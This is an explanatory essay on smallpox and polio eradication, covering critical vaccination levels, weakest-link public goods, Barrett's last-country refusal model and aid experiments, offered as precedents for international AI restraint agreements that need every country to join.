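# Smallpox and polio eradication as precedents for an AI agreement that every country must join

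## What eradication is and why one country can prevent it

Eradicating a disease means ending its transmission everywhere in the world, deliberately and for good, so that people no longer need protection from it. Governments have done this with one human disease, smallpox, which still killed between 1.5 and 2 million people a year in the mid-1960s. Since 1988 they have been trying to eradicate polio, a viral infection that can paralyse children. Unlike most international projects, an eradication campaign cannot succeed while the disease survives in even one country, however well the others have done.

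People who design agreements to restrain dangerous artificial intelligence look to smallpox and polio because they expect that their agreements will also need every country to take part. If one state, or one company inside it, could build a system that does serious harm across borders, restraint by everyone else would not protect anyone from it. Smallpox is a rare case in which an international effort that needed every country succeeded.

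### Control, elimination and eradication

For decades, some public-health writers used "eradication" to mean the extinction of a germ, while others meant only the end of transmission in one area. In 1997 the Dahlem Workshop, a meeting on the science of eradication, ranked the terms in an order that Walter Dowdle explains in *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication*. Control reduces a disease, such as a diarrhoeal disease, to a level that people in a given place find acceptable, and the measures have to continue. Elimination reduces new infections to zero within a defined area, as many countries have done with measles and polio, but the measures still have to continue because the infection can return from outside. Eradication reduces infections to zero worldwide and permanently, so the measures can stop. Dowdle ranks extinction above eradication and defines it as the point where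 the germ no longer exists even in a laboratory, but he has no example of it.

Economists define control, the lowest rung of the ladder, a little differently. In *Eradication versus control* (2004), Scott Barrett defines it as a public policy that holds a disease below the level that would result if individuals only protected themselves. This separates the effect of government policy from that of private choices. People do get vaccinated without being told to, but each vaccinated person also protects others who might have caught the disease from them, an effect known as herd immunity. People who weigh only their own risk ignore that benefit, so private choices lead to too little vaccination.

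Few diseases are candidates for eradication. Dowdle lists three biological and technical requirements: a tool that interrupts transmission, a practical way of detecting infection, and a germ that cannot complete its life cycle without humans. In 1993 an international task force reviewed more than 80 infectious diseases and judged six eradicable. Smallpox was unusually well suited to eradication because it had no animal reservoir, its rash made cases easy to recognise, survivors were immune for life, and a freeze-dried vaccine that did not need refrigeration was available from the 1950s. Earlier campaigns against hookworm, yellow fever, yaws and malaria failed.

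### The two campaigns

In 1958 the Soviet Union's deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed a ten-year campaign against smallpox to the World Health Assembly, the governing body of the World Health Organization (WHO). The assembly adopted the plan in 1959, when the disease was endemic in 59 countries, meaning it circulated there continuously without arriving from abroad. Little happened for several years; the Center for Global Development's *Eradicating Smallpox* puts spending in the early 1960s at about half a million dollars a year. An intensified programme began on 1 January 1967, when smallpox was still endemic in 31 countries, and by September 1973 that number had fallen to five. Somalia recorded the last endemic case in October 1977, and in May 1980 the assembly declared smallpox eradicated.

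The World Health Assembly launched the polio campaign in 1988, when the WHO estimated that the virus was endemic in more than 125 countries. Cases had fallen by about 99 per cent by 2000, according to Fine's *Population Immunity and Polio Eradication* (2024). Of the three types of wild poliovirus, type 2 stopped circulating in 1999 and type 3 in 2012, leaving only type 1. As late as 2004, the campaign expected to reach zero cases around 2005. In October 2026 the wild virus was still endemic in Afghanistan and Pakistan alone, and Afghanistan had already recorded twice as many cases that year as in all of 2025, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026). Other countries also have circulating strains that descend from the live oral vaccine and have regained the ability to spread and paralyse.

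### The critical vaccination level

The amount of vaccination needed to end transmission in one country depends on how contagious the disease is. Epidemiologists express this as the basic reproduction number, R0, which is the average number of people one infected person would infect if nobody were immune.

If R0 is 5, one case leads to five, and those five lead to twenty-five. If four of every five people are immune, four of the five people each case would have infected are protected. Each case then leads to only one new case, and the outbreak neither grows nor shrinks. In general, the infection holds steady when all but one of the R0 people a case would have infected are immune, a share of (R0 − 1)/R0, or 1 − 1/R0. This share is the critical vaccination level. For R0 = 5, it is 80 per cent.

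On either side of that level the outcomes diverge quickly. If p is the share of people immune, each case produces (1 − p) × R0 new ones. With R0 = 5 and 90 per cent immune, the figure is 0.5, so 100 cases lead to 50, then 25, and the disease dies out. With 70 per cent immune it is 1.5, and 100 cases become 150, then 225. (They do not grow for ever, because people who recover are immune too, but newborn children keep supplying the disease with new hosts.)

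The real values of R0 are uncertain. *Extracting key information from historical data to quantify the transmission dynamics* (Nishiura, Brockmann and Eichner, 2008) lists estimates for smallpox, including 3.5 to 6 from outbreaks in Europe and the United States and 6.9 from a 1967 outbreak in Abakaliki, Nigeria. It also lists an estimate of 5.0, but that figure was calculated from a proposed vaccination target, so it isn't evidence that the target was right. In 1959 the WHO's planners aimed to vaccinate 80 per cent of the population, but if the Nigerian estimate is closer to the truth, they needed to vaccinate more than 85 per cent.

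The range for polio is much wider. The virus spreads through faeces, so transmission depends heavily on sanitation, and Fine gives values from about 4 in wealthy populations to 30 in poor ones. The critical level therefore ranges from 75 to 97 per cent.

Even these figures are probably too low, because the formula assumes that immunity is complete and lasting and that people mix at random. Oral polio vaccine works less well in poor tropical populations, where the virus also spreads most easily. People mix mostly with their neighbours, so a poorly vaccinated community can keep an infection going inside a well-vaccinated country. In India in the early 1960s, some districts reached 90 per cent smallpox vaccination coverage, yet outbreaks continued in remote villages and slums, partly because vaccinators filled their quotas by repeatedly vaccinating the same schoolchildren while missing children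 who were not at school.

The formula also accounts only for mass vaccination. Health workers can bring the number of new infections per case below one by other means, such as isolating patients and vaccinating the people around them, and the later smallpox programme relied heavily on these measures. The 80 per cent figure is best read as an example of a more general requirement that every country use some combination of measures to keep the average number of new infections per case below one.

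### Why the lowest coverage decides

In *Global Disease Eradication*, Barrett extends this condition to the whole world. A country eliminates the disease if its coverage reaches the critical level. The world eradicates the disease if every endemic country eliminates it, which means that even the lowest national coverage among them must reach the critical level.

If four endemic countries, each with R0 = 5, vaccinate 95, 90, 85 and 60 per cent of their people, the average is 82.5 per cent, above the 80 per cent needed to stop transmission. But in the fourth country each case still leads to two more, and the disease persists. If the first country then vaccinates its last 5 per cent, the average rises, but the disease still persists in the fourth. The extra coverage may only speed the first country's own decline and leave it a margin against imported cases. The average would matter only if people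 everywhere mixed with foreigners as freely as with their compatriots, in which case, as Barrett points out, elimination and eradication would be the same thing.

Partial progress in the fourth country does not count towards eradication either. Raising coverage from 60 to 75 per cent would greatly reduce infections there, which would benefit its people, but the disease would still be endemic and other countries would still have to guard against it.

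Barrett assumes for simplicity that R0 is the same everywhere, but for polio it varies between countries. A wealthy country where R0 is 4 can stop transmission with 80 per cent of its people immune, while a poor country where R0 is 30 can fail to stop it with 95 per cent immune. The country preventing eradication is therefore the one that has not reached its own critical level of immunity, and it may well have vaccinated a larger share of its people than countries that stopped transmission long ago.

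Barrett's condition applies only to countries where the disease is endemic, not to every country. Some populations are too small to sustain an infection; measles, for example, is endemic only in countries of at least half a million people. In 1967, 31 countries had smallpox to eliminate. But the number of countries that must act can grow during a campaign, because the disease can spread to countries that are free of it. Smallpox returned to Botswana from South Africa, and refugees from the war of independence carried it back into Bangladesh. At the very end of the campaign, war in Ethiopia caused it to spread to Somalia.

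### Eradication as a weakest-link good

Economists call a benefit a public good if nobody can be excluded from it and one person's use leaves no less for others. Smallpox eradication meets this definition, since countries that paid nothing towards the campaign were as free of the disease as those that paid most. The usual worry about public goods is free riding, where each party leaves the others to pay and too little gets done.

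How serious that worry is depends on how the contributions combine. In textbook theory, everyone gets the sum of the contributions. In the 1980s, the economist Jack Hirshleifer described two other possibilities. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution determines how much everyone gets, while under the best-shot rule the largest one does.

His example of the weakest link, retold by Michael Brooks in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, is a low-lying island called Anarchia. Each inhabitant builds a dyke along their own stretch of coast. When the sea rises, it comes in over the lowest dyke and floods the whole island, so the height of that dyke determines everyone's protection. The table applies the three rules to the same contributions of 2, 3 and 5.

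| Rule | Example | Result | If the 5 becomes 6 | If the 2 becomes 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | Money paid into a common fund | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| Weakest-link | Height of dykes around an island | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Best-shot | Quality of the best vaccine any laboratory develops | 5 | 6 | 5 |

The rules differ in how much weight each contribution carries. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985) ranks contributions from smallest to largest and gives each a weight. Summation gives every contribution a weight of one, while the weakest-link rule gives one to the smallest and zero to the rest. If the weights decline more gradually, the smallest contributions matter most but larger ones still count.

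Free riding looks much less attractive when the smallest contribution determines the outcome for everyone. Brooks reproduces a textbook game in which contributing costs a player 1, and each of the two players receives a benefit of 2 only if both contribute. If the other player contributes, contributing leaves you with 1 and holding back leaves you with 0. If the other player holds back, contributing leaves you with -1 and holding back leaves you with 0. Both contributing is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Neither contributing is also an equilibrium, because each player wants to contribute only if it expects the other to.

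Laboratory evidence supports this. In Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, people played under all three rules, moving in turn. The results strongly confirmed the theory's prediction that free riding is least under the weakest-link rule and greatest under best-shot. This is only partly encouraging for eradication, because both players in the textbook game gain equally from success, whereas countries face very different costs and benefits. Barrett shows that the last country with a disease may not find elimination worthwhile.

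Brooks has a more basic objection to the island story. An anxious owner can build a dyke around all of their own land, including the inland boundary, and stay dry however low the neighbours' dykes are. On a square island split down the middle between two owners, this means walling three side-lengths instead of two. This is wasteful, because if the second owner then walls only their own coast, the two have built five side-lengths between them, when four around the outside would have protected both.

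A country could protect its own people from smallpox by vaccinating them, without waiting for other countries to eliminate the disease. Rich countries had eliminated smallpox before the intensified programme began, and vaccination kept them largely safe while the disease killed people elsewhere. But they had to keep vaccinating. In 1968 the United States carried out more than 14 million smallpox vaccinations and revaccinations, even though it no longer had the disease. No country could safely stop until the last endemic country had eliminated smallpox.

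## When a country eliminates a disease unaided and when the last one refuses

Whether the last endemic country eliminates the disease depends on what it stands to gain. In 2003 Barrett combined the critical vaccination level with the costs governments face. He found that a country can have good reason not to eliminate a disease even when the world would be better off without it.

### The costs a government weighs

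Besides R0, the model uses four quantities:

- c is the cost of vaccinating one person. It includes side effects as well as the dose itself, which may cost only pennies. (The smallpox vaccine kills a few of every million people who receive it.)
- b is the cost of one infection, including the value of a life if the disease is deadly.
- α is the share of a person's infection risk that arises at home. The rest comes from abroad, so more travel and trade mean a lower α.
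- r is the discount rate, which measures how much less a government cares about later costs than about present ones.

In this model, private choices never eliminate a disease unless vaccination is free. As coverage nears the critical level, the chance of infection falls towards zero while vaccination still costs c, so the last few people have no reason to get vaccinated.

Suppose an invented disease has R0 = 5, so the critical level is 80 per cent. Vaccination costs 300 dollars, an infection costs 100 dollars, and α is 0.4. The example uses a mild disease and an expensive vaccine because that combination gives a government a hard choice. While the disease is present everywhere, each government picks the coverage that minimises its own people's combined cost of vaccination and infection. When all countries are alike, Barrett's formula for that coverage is 1 − c/[(1 + α)bR0], which gives 57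 per cent here, so every country controls the disease without eliminating it.

### Why control invites free riding

If the countries could agree on a common level of vaccination coverage, they would choose 70 per cent, since each country's vaccination also protects its neighbours. But the agreement would be hard to keep, because once the others are at 70 per cent, fewer infections arrive from abroad and any one country does best by cutting its own coverage to 47.5 per cent. This lowers its total cost from 255 to 245 dollars per head, while its neighbours bear some of the extra risk. Economists call such choices strategic substitutes, meaning that the more others do, the less each country gains by doing more itself.

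More detailed models have the same problem. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* (Klepac, Megiddo and colleagues, 2016) simulated epidemics in a region of identical countries that could join a coalition and set their vaccination coverage together. With 15 countries, the only stable coalition had three members. A larger one would have cut infections so much that countries did better outside it, where they were protected without paying for the extra vaccination. The coalition could punish outsiders by restricting travel, though this also harmed its own members. The model assumed that vaccination would have to continue for ever, so it left out the incentive of eventually being able to stop.

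A country that eliminates a disease on its own has to keep guarding against its return. Mongolia and Cambodia both eliminated measles, then lost their elimination status after large outbreaks linked to imported cases. *Challenges for Sustaining Measles Elimination* describes some such successes as "Pyrrhic victories", because the countries that made the effort remained exposed to those that had not. Elimination may also fail to save money. *Can Economic Analysis Contribute to Disease Elimination and Eradication?* (Sicuri, Evans and Tediosi, 2015) reviewed 43 economic studies, including one of malaria in eight countries, which put the chance that elimination would save money over 50 years, compared with control, at between 0 and 42 per cent. Elimination might still be worth paying for because of the illness it prevents.

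This changes once every other country has eliminated the disease. If the last country eliminates it too, the disease is eradicated and vaccination can stop. That country can compare a single large cost now with a smaller cost that never ends.

### The last country's test and the world's test

Suppose the invented disease survives in only one country, so its people can catch it only from within the country. If the government lives with the disease, it does best by vaccinating 15 per cent of the population. Each period, this costs 45 dollars per head for vaccination and 110.50 for infections, a total of 155.50. Eliminating the disease means vaccinating 80 per cent of the population once, which costs 240 dollars per head, with no further costs afterwards.

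To compare the two, the government converts the endless stream of 155.50 dollars per period into a single sum today by dividing 155.50 by r. If one period is 25 years, about the time before a new generation needs vaccinating, and the government discounts at 3 per cent a year, r is 0.75 and the stream is worth 207 dollars. Elimination costs 240 dollars, so the government keeps the disease.

Barrett's general test for the last country makes the same comparison in symbols. It eliminates if

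[1 − (αb + c)²/(4αbcR0)] / (1 − 1/R0) ≥ r

The best control policy costs 155.50c for one period, and elimination costs 240c once. The ratio of the first cost to the second is about 0.65, which is below 0.75.

For the world as a whole, the alternative to eradication is that every country keeps the disease and all of them vaccinate at the best common level, 70 per cent. That costs 255 dollars per head in each period, or 340 as a sum today. Eradication costs 240, so the world gains 100 dollars per head from it. In general, the world gains if

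[1 − c/(4bR0)] / (1 − 1/R0) ≥ r

With these numbers, the left side is about 1.06, which is above 0.75, so the world should eradicate the disease. But the last country refuses because eliminating the disease would leave it $33 per person worse off.

The two tests can give different results because the last country counts only its own gains, not the benefit to every other country of being permanently free of the disease. Its own gains are also smaller than they were at the start. Each country that eliminates the disease stops exporting it, which lowers the risk to the remaining countries and leaves them with slightly less to gain from eliminating it themselves.

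If the government were more patient and discounted at 2 per cent a year instead of 3, r would be 0.5, living with the disease would cost 311 dollars, and the country would eliminate it. The switch comes at about 2.6 per cent. A higher R0 can also lead the country to choose elimination, which is surprising because epidemiologists usually regard a low R0 as favourable to eradication. A higher R0 raises the critical level and so the cost of reaching it, but it also makes the disease more damaging where it remains, and in Barrett's model this second effect is stronger. At R0 = 7, the same country, discounting at 3 per cent, would choose elimination.

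Both tests apply only to what economists call interior solutions, where the best level of control lies between no vaccination and the critical level. If αb is at least as large as c, the last country's best coverage already reaches the critical level, so it eliminates the disease and the test is unnecessary. This is usually the case for a deadly disease with a cheap vaccine. If vaccination costs so much relative to infection that the last country would rather not vaccinate at all, it compares elimination with the cost of leaving the disease alone.

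### Four possible situations

In his 2004 article, Barrett sorted eradication into four cases according to how the costs and benefits fall.

| Case | A country's choice while others have the disease | Its choice once all others have eliminated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not worth doing | Control | Control | Control, which is also best for the world |
| Done unilaterally | Eliminate | Eliminate | Eradication without any agreement |
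| Coordination game | Control | Eliminate | Either control everywhere or eradication |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Control | Control | Control, though the world would gain from eradication |

Governments behave the same way in the top and bottom rows, so a country's refusal to eliminate a disease doesn't by itself show that it is failing the rest of the world. Eradication may cost more than it is worth. Telling the two cases apart requires estimating every country's costs and benefits.

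In a coordination game, each country wants to do its part if it is sure the others will. An international body can help by setting a common goal and publishing reliable information about who is keeping to it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country gains by holding back, whatever the others do, but all of them are worse off when they all hold back. Reliable information doesn't help in that case, and Barrett concludes that somebody would have to enforce the agreement.

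The WHO's constitution lets it adopt regulations against the international spread of disease, but not punish a state that ignores them. By 2004 it had used this power only twice, relying instead on recommendations and moral pressure, which had mostly failed. In the polio campaign it tried publicly naming countries that fell behind. Such criticism may sway a government that is nearly indifferent between vaccinating and not, but it doesn't change the costs of vaccination or infection.

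Smallpox does not seem to have been a prisoner's dilemma. Rich countries eliminated it on their own. India stood to gain about as much from eradication as the United States, which saved some $150 million a year, and the extra cost to India of eliminating the disease was only about $17 million. India had tried to eliminate it and failed because it lacked the technical and managerial skills. Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, attributes the difficulty to this lack of capacity in some countries and argues that in theory free riding should not have threatened eradication at all. The problem was countries that wanted eradication but lacked the means, so the campaign's success is much weaker evidence about countries that have the means but do not want to act.

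### Ten countries and one refusal

A simpler invented example shows how much can depend on a single country. Ten countries have a disease, and eliminating it at home costs each of them 10. Each gains 15, but only once the disease is gone everywhere. If all ten eliminate it, each ends up 5 ahead, and none would do better by dropping out. If none does, a country that acted alone would pay 10 and gain nothing. Both outcomes are therefore Nash equilibria.

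All ten prefer the first equilibrium, but each must be very confident in the others to choose it. Suppose a country thinks each of the other nine is 95 per cent likely to succeed, independently of the rest. The chance that all nine do is then only 63 per cent, so its expected gain is about 9.5, less than the 10 it would have to pay. Elimination becomes worthwhile only when it thinks each of the others is at least about 96 per cent likely to succeed. A campaign can therefore stall even though every government wants it to succeed.

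Suppose instead that one of the ten countries would gain only 6 from eradication. Joining would cost it 10, so it refuses, even if it is sure the other nine will take part. The nine then forgo a net gain of 5 each, or 45 in all. They could persuade it to join by paying it slightly more than 4 in total, since exactly 4 would leave it indifferent. If they go ahead without paying, each of them loses 10.

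The last country may refuse even if it is no different from the others. In the earlier example, ten identical countries each gain 15 from eradication. Suppose 8 of that 15 comes from the end of imported infections. A country gets those 8 once the other nine have eliminated the disease. Eliminating it at home then brings only 7 more, at a cost of 10, so the country refuses. Any of the ten would do the same if it were last, even though eradication would bring the group a net gain of 50.

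Here Barrett departs from the usual account of eradication as a weakest-link good, in which the smallest contribution decides the result. Sandler and Arce (2002), in *A conceptual framework for understanding global and transnational public goods for health*, classified health measures partly by how countries' contributions combine, to work out where international cooperation is needed. In a 2001 passage that Barrett quotes, they wrote that the success of eradication "hinges on the country that does the least". Barrett agrees, but he disputes the inference that countries need only to coordinate. Whether the country doing the least wants to do more depends on its costs and its share of the benefits, and when that share is too small, coordination will not be enough.

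### What the model leaves out

Barrett's model treats all countries as identical, so it has no equilibrium in which some eliminate a disease while others keep it. In reality, countries are usually split this way, as they were with smallpox in 1967 and are with polio now. Differences between countries can make cooperation harder, as with the tenth country above, but they also mean that some countries gain enough to pay for the others. When Klepac and colleagues allowed costs and transmission to vary between countries, coalitions produced more even vaccination coverage across the region than countries acting alone.

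Barrett's formula also assumes that vaccinating the last child costs the same as vaccinating the first. A real campaign covers the easy places first and then has to reach remote or hostile ones, where each vaccination costs more. Sicuri and colleagues report that a study of lymphatic filariasis, a parasitic disease that causes severe swelling, found control more cost-effective than elimination over ten years because curing the last few people was so expensive. Rising costs make the last country more likely to refuse than the formula implies.

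His model also assumes that each government achieves the coverage level it chooses. But people within a country can free ride on each other, just as countries do. *Social Contact Networks and Disease Eradicability under Voluntary Vaccination* points to England and Wales, where uptake of the whooping cough vaccine fell in the 1970s, and suggests that such self-interest may have contributed. A government that sincerely wants elimination may still fall short because of what *Economic considerations for the eradication endgame* (2013) describes as the "most vaccine-wary communities". Outsiders may find it hard to tell such a government from one that isn't trying.

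The weakest part of the model is its treatment of time. It assumes that the disease disappears as soon as a country raises its coverage to the critical level, with no long campaign and no risk of failure. Barrett also does not specify how long a period lasts, and the result depends on it. With R0 = 5, the left side of the last country's test cannot fall below 5/9 so long as the country's best control policy involves some vaccination. If a period were one year and r were 0.03, such a country would always eliminate the disease. It refuses in the example above only because the example assumes that one round of vaccination lasts a generation. A country that would otherwise not vaccinate at all could still refuse with one-year periods, but only if infections cost it very little compared with vaccination.

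Barrett's risk calculation also has a smaller inconsistency. When several countries have the disease, the risk depends on the share of people who are unvaccinated, but when only one has it, the risk depends on how far coverage falls short of the critical level. This exaggerates the difference between the world's test and the last country's. Using the second method for both would reduce the world's cost of living with the invented disease from 340 to 293 dollars per head, which is still more than the 240 dollars that eradication costs. The last country's refusal would therefore still be a loss for the world.

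These weaknesses make the model a poor guide to how often a last country will refuse. Its more modest result is that a project can be worthwhile for all countries together but not for the one country whose help it needs. This seems sound, since the ten-country example shows it with arithmetic alone.

### Eradication against permanent high control

In *Optimal Disease Eradication*, Barrett and Hoel (2007) looked for the best policy against a disease that changes over time, rather than a static one. They found that where eradication is feasible, the best programme either eradicates the disease or vaccinates at a low rate. A high vaccination rate that stops short of eradication is never best. Under special conditions, the best policy is either eradication or no vaccination at all.

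The invented disease helps to explain why. If every country held coverage at 79 per cent, each would pay 237 dollars per head for vaccination in every period, and some people would still fall ill. At 80 per cent, each would pay 240 dollars per head once, and the disease would be eradicated. The last percentage point prevents few infections in the short run, but it brings the eradication dividend, which is the money saved once nobody has to pay for infections or vaccinations. Countries that stop just short of eradication bear most of the cost and never receive this dividend.

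Estimates for polio follow the same pattern. Sicuri and colleagues summarise a 2007 model of the four areas where the wild virus was then still endemic. Routine vaccination costing about 3.5 billion dollars over 20 years could leave 200,000 people paralysed every year. Holding cases to about 1,500 a year could cost around 10 billion dollars, nearly three times as much, and would still not eliminate the virus.

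The case for eradication is even stronger when a disease is new, because fewer people need to be vaccinated if it has not yet become established. Barrett gave this as an economic reason to act quickly against SARS, a respiratory disease that had emerged shortly before he wrote.

Barrett and Hoel's result applies when eradication is an available choice, which it often isn't for a single government. A country that has eliminated polio cannot end the disease in Afghanistan by vaccinating more of its own children, and while the virus circulates there, the country has good reason to keep its own coverage high. So continued vaccination can be sensible for each country even when it would be wasteful for the world. Barrett infers that the best economic candidates for eradication are diseases that rich countries have already eliminated at home, because those countries still pay for protection and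 may therefore be willing to fund the last endemic country's campaign.

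## Why rich states pay for elimination elsewhere

A rich country that has already eliminated a disease gains very little by vaccinating more of its own people. Eradication would let it stop vaccinating, so money it spends abroad may do more for its own citizens than the same money spent at home.

This reasoning does not apply to ordinary disease control. When Barrett wrote in 2004, measles killed about 750,000 children a year in developing countries, while many industrialised countries had eliminated it. Helping poor countries control measles would have saved many lives, but rich countries would still have had to vaccinate, so Barrett classes such help as aid. Paying for eradication is closer to an investment, because rich countries receive the eradication dividend in return.

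### When a gift benefits the giver

Jayaraman and Kanbur (1999), in *International Public Goods and the Case for Foreign Aid*, asked when a donor that cares only about itself should give money to a poorer country. In their model, the donor first chooses how much to give the poorer country and how much to contribute directly to a shared good. The recipient then divides its income between the good and its own consumption.

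Whether a donor country gains by giving depends on how countries' contributions to a public good combine. With a summation good that both countries can produce equally well, the gift changes nothing. If the donor gives 10 million dollars, the recipient contributes 10 million more and the donor 10 million less. Economists call this the neutrality theorem. With a best-shot good, the donor should spend the money on its own effort. With a weakest-link good, the donor can gain by giving, because anything it contributes beyond the recipient's level is wasted. Jayaraman and Kanbur regard vaccine research as probably a best-shot good and an immunisation programme as probably a weakest-link good, so a donor should do the research itself and help the recipient to immunise.

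*Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods* (Lei, Tucker and Vesely, 2007) illustrates the gain from aid with a game. A rich country has 6.25 units of wealth and a poor one has 3.75. Each divides its wealth between consumption and a weakest-link good, and scores points for both. Without aid, the poor country does best by contributing 2 units, since contributing 3 would leave it too little to consume. The rich country matches the 2 and scores 25 points, while the poor one scores 19. If the rich country raises only its own contribution to 3, the level of the good stays at 2 and the rich country's score falls to 23. If it also gives the poor country one unit, both can contribute 3, and the scores rise to 27 and 25. Aid brings larger gains when the gap in wealth is wider. If the rich country starts with 8.25 units and the poor one with 1.75, a gift of 3 units raises the rich country's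 score from 19 to 27 and the poor one's from 9 to 25.

Giving is not always worth the cost, though, because a recipient usually spends only part of any extra income on the shared good. If it spends 20 cents of each extra dollar this way, the donor must match those 20 cents with its own contribution before the level rises. The donor then pays $1.20 for 20 cents' worth of improvement, or $6 for each dollar's worth. That would fall to $2 if the donor could make sure that the whole gift went to the good and that the recipient did not cut its own spending in response. A donor that has already eliminated a disease doesn't need to match anything, so it would pay $5 without those assurances and $1 with them.

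Donors can also lower the recipient's costs. *On the voluntary provision of “weakest‐link” public goods* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2019) finds that when players have private information, lower costs for even one player benefit all of them. For diseases that countries control but do not eradicate, Barrett suggests buying vaccine in bulk to lower its price.

### Money or help in kind

Donors can give money, which the recipient may spend as it likes, or vaccine, equipment and staff. Vicary and Sandler compared the two in *Weakest-Link Public Goods* (2002), using a model in which countries first decide on gifts and then on their own contributions. According to Lei and colleagues' summary, money can be better for both countries when they produce the good equally efficiently. Reviewing such models in *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology* (2016), Caparrós and Finus note that the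 case for giving is stronger if the good costs less to produce in the recipient's country than in the donor's.

Aid in kind should often have the same effect as cash. A recipient given a million dollars' worth of vaccine can cut its own vaccine budget by a million and spend the money elsewhere. But it cannot cut that budget below zero, so a gift in kind larger than its whole budget for a good gives it more of that good than it would have bought with cash.

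Lei and colleagues tested this with 140 students at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand in 2004 and 2005. The students played in fixed pairs for 30 rounds, one with the rich country's wealth and the other with the poor country's, labelled only Type A and Type B. Some pairs could give only money, others only aid in kind, and a third group could choose. In theory every pair should have reached a level of 3, whichever form the aid took. The table gives averages for the last 20 rounds, when the players had learned the game.

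| Wealth of the pair | Form of aid | Net aid (best amount) | Level of the good | Rich player's score | Poor player's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25 and 3.75 | Money | 0.89 (1) | 2.42 | 23.5 | 22.0 |
| 6.25 and 3.75 | In kind | 0.94 (1) | 2.20 | 22.1 | 20.3 |
| 8.25 and 1.75 | Money | 2.82 (3) | 2.46 | 23.8 | 22.0 |
| 8.25 and 1.75 | In kind | 2.73 (3) | 2.77 | 25.7 | 23.1 |

All four groups fell short of 3. Money worked better than help in kind between players of similar wealth. Much of their loss came from mismatched contributions, as when one player put in 3 and the other 2, wasting a unit, and money reduced that waste. Help in kind worked better when the wealth gap was wide, because poor players spent some of the cash on their own consumption and help in kind made that harder.

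The scores also suggest that giving aid benefits rich players mainly when the gap between rich and poor is wide. In the more equal pairs, rich players averaged 22 to 24 points, less than the 25 they could have scored without aid if both players had contributed 2. In the unequal pairs they averaged 24 to 26, well above the 19 they could have reached alone. But Lei and colleagues did not run a group without aid, and such a group would probably also have scored below its theoretical best.

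When rich players could choose, they mostly gave aid in kind rather than money, regardless of the gap between the two players. In the more equal pairs, they gave in kind 212 times and gave money 67 times, although giving in kind lowered the pair's joint result by about 6 per cent. Lei and colleagues think the rich players may have wanted control over how the other player used the aid.

The gap between donors and endemic countries in the smallpox and polio campaigns was much more like the wide gap in the experiment, which modestly supports sending vaccine and staff rather than cash. The support is only modest because the students, unlike real donors, could not attach conditions to cash. Jayaraman and Kanbur warn that conditions are hard to enforce. A donor that cares about the recipient's people will hesitate to cut off aid when their government breaks the terms, and the government knows this.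 A purely selfish donor has a similar problem in an eradication campaign, because withdrawing the money would also delay its own benefits from eradication.

### Agreements among unlike countries

When many countries are involved, it also matters who pays. Caparrós and Finus (2020) studied agreements to raise the level of a weakest-link good. In their model, each country has a preferred level, the one it would choose if all the others matched it. Members of an agreement choose the level that maximises their combined net benefit. The agreement is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

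If all countries are alike, they prefer the same level and need no agreement. The model leaves out imported infections, which in Barrett's account can make even identical countries refuse. If countries differ and cannot pay each other, no agreement that raises the level is stable. Such an agreement has to include the country with the lowest preferred level, which is better off outside because the agreement requires it to do more than it wants.

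If members can pay each other, the agreement can give each one what it would get by leaving, plus a share of whatever is left over. This works as long as the members who would lose by leaving have enough at stake to compensate those who would gain. Caparrós and Finus prove that, with these payments, countries that differ from one another always have at least one stable agreement that raises the level and leaves all of them better off, though it may not include every country.

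Whether full membership is stable depends on the kind of inequality. In an example from the Caparrós and Finus working paper, each country's net benefit is b(10Q − Q²/2) − q²/2, where q is the country's own contribution, Q is the smallest contribution by any country, and b is the weight the country puts on the good. The left-hand column below uses the paper's four weights, and the right-hand column applies the same formula to a group with one very reluctant member.

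| | One keen country | One reluctant country |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (b) | 4, 5, 5, 10 | 1, 10, 10, 10 |
| Level without an agreement | 8 | 5 |
| Level if all four join | 8.57 | 8.86 |
| Increase in total net benefit | 0.4 per cent | 23 per cent |
| Combined gain of those who gain by leaving | 1.16 | 14.9 |
| Combined loss of those who lose by leaving | 2.54 | 1.02 |
| Full membership stable with payments | Yes | No |

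In the first group, the keen country would lose 2.54 if it left, because the other three would settle for a lower level. It can therefore pay each of them enough to stay. Without the keen country, the other three could not sustain an agreement, even if they paid one another.

The second group also fails to hold its agreement together, though it has much more to gain. The reluctant country would need to be paid at least 14.9 to stay. The other three could easily afford this, since the agreement is worth about 92 to each of them. But each would lose only 0.34 by leaving, because the remaining two would keep paying the reluctant country to do nearly as much. So each prefers to let the others pay. Countries can still free ride on the payments, even though the weakest-link rule discourages free riding on the work itself.

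Caparrós and Finus find that this holds more generally. An agreement is most likely to be stable when one country wants much more than the rest and the others want similar amounts, a little below the average. It is least likely to be stable when one country wants far less than the others. Unfortunately, the inequalities that make agreements stable also tend to leave little to gain from them.

If the last endemic country wants eradication much less than everyone else does, it resembles the reluctant member of the second group. Eradication has one advantage over the example because it either happens or does not. If a single rich country would profit from paying the whole bill, the result is the same whether or not the other donors stay.

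### What smallpox eradication cost and saved

Smallpox met that condition easily. Barrett estimates the world's benefit from eradication at about $1.35 billion a year, with 1967 as the base year. International donors spent about $100 million over roughly ten years. Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance* gives $98 million from donors and another $200 million from the endemic countries, so donors paid about a third of the total. Endemic countries had their own reasons to vaccinate, so donors had to cover only the extra cost of going from control to elimination.

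At Barrett's discount rate of 3 per cent a year, savings of $1.35 billion a year have a present value of $45 billion ($1.35 billion/0.03), which is 450 times the donors' $100 million. The American share of the savings, about $150 million a year, has a present value of about $5 billion, or 50 times what all the donors contributed.

These ratios depend on several choices. They are calculated as if the savings began at once, although the campaign took ten years. Spreading the spending evenly over those years and starting the savings at the end lowers the ratios to about 390 and 44. Counting the endemic countries' $200 million as well as the donors' money lowers the original 450 to about 150, and using a discount rate of 5 per cent instead of 3 lowers that to about 90. Eradication was an excellent investment on all of these estimates.

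According to Global Policy, the United States, the largest donor, recovers its contribution every 26 days. If it had paid the full $98 million, it would have recovered the money in about eight months.

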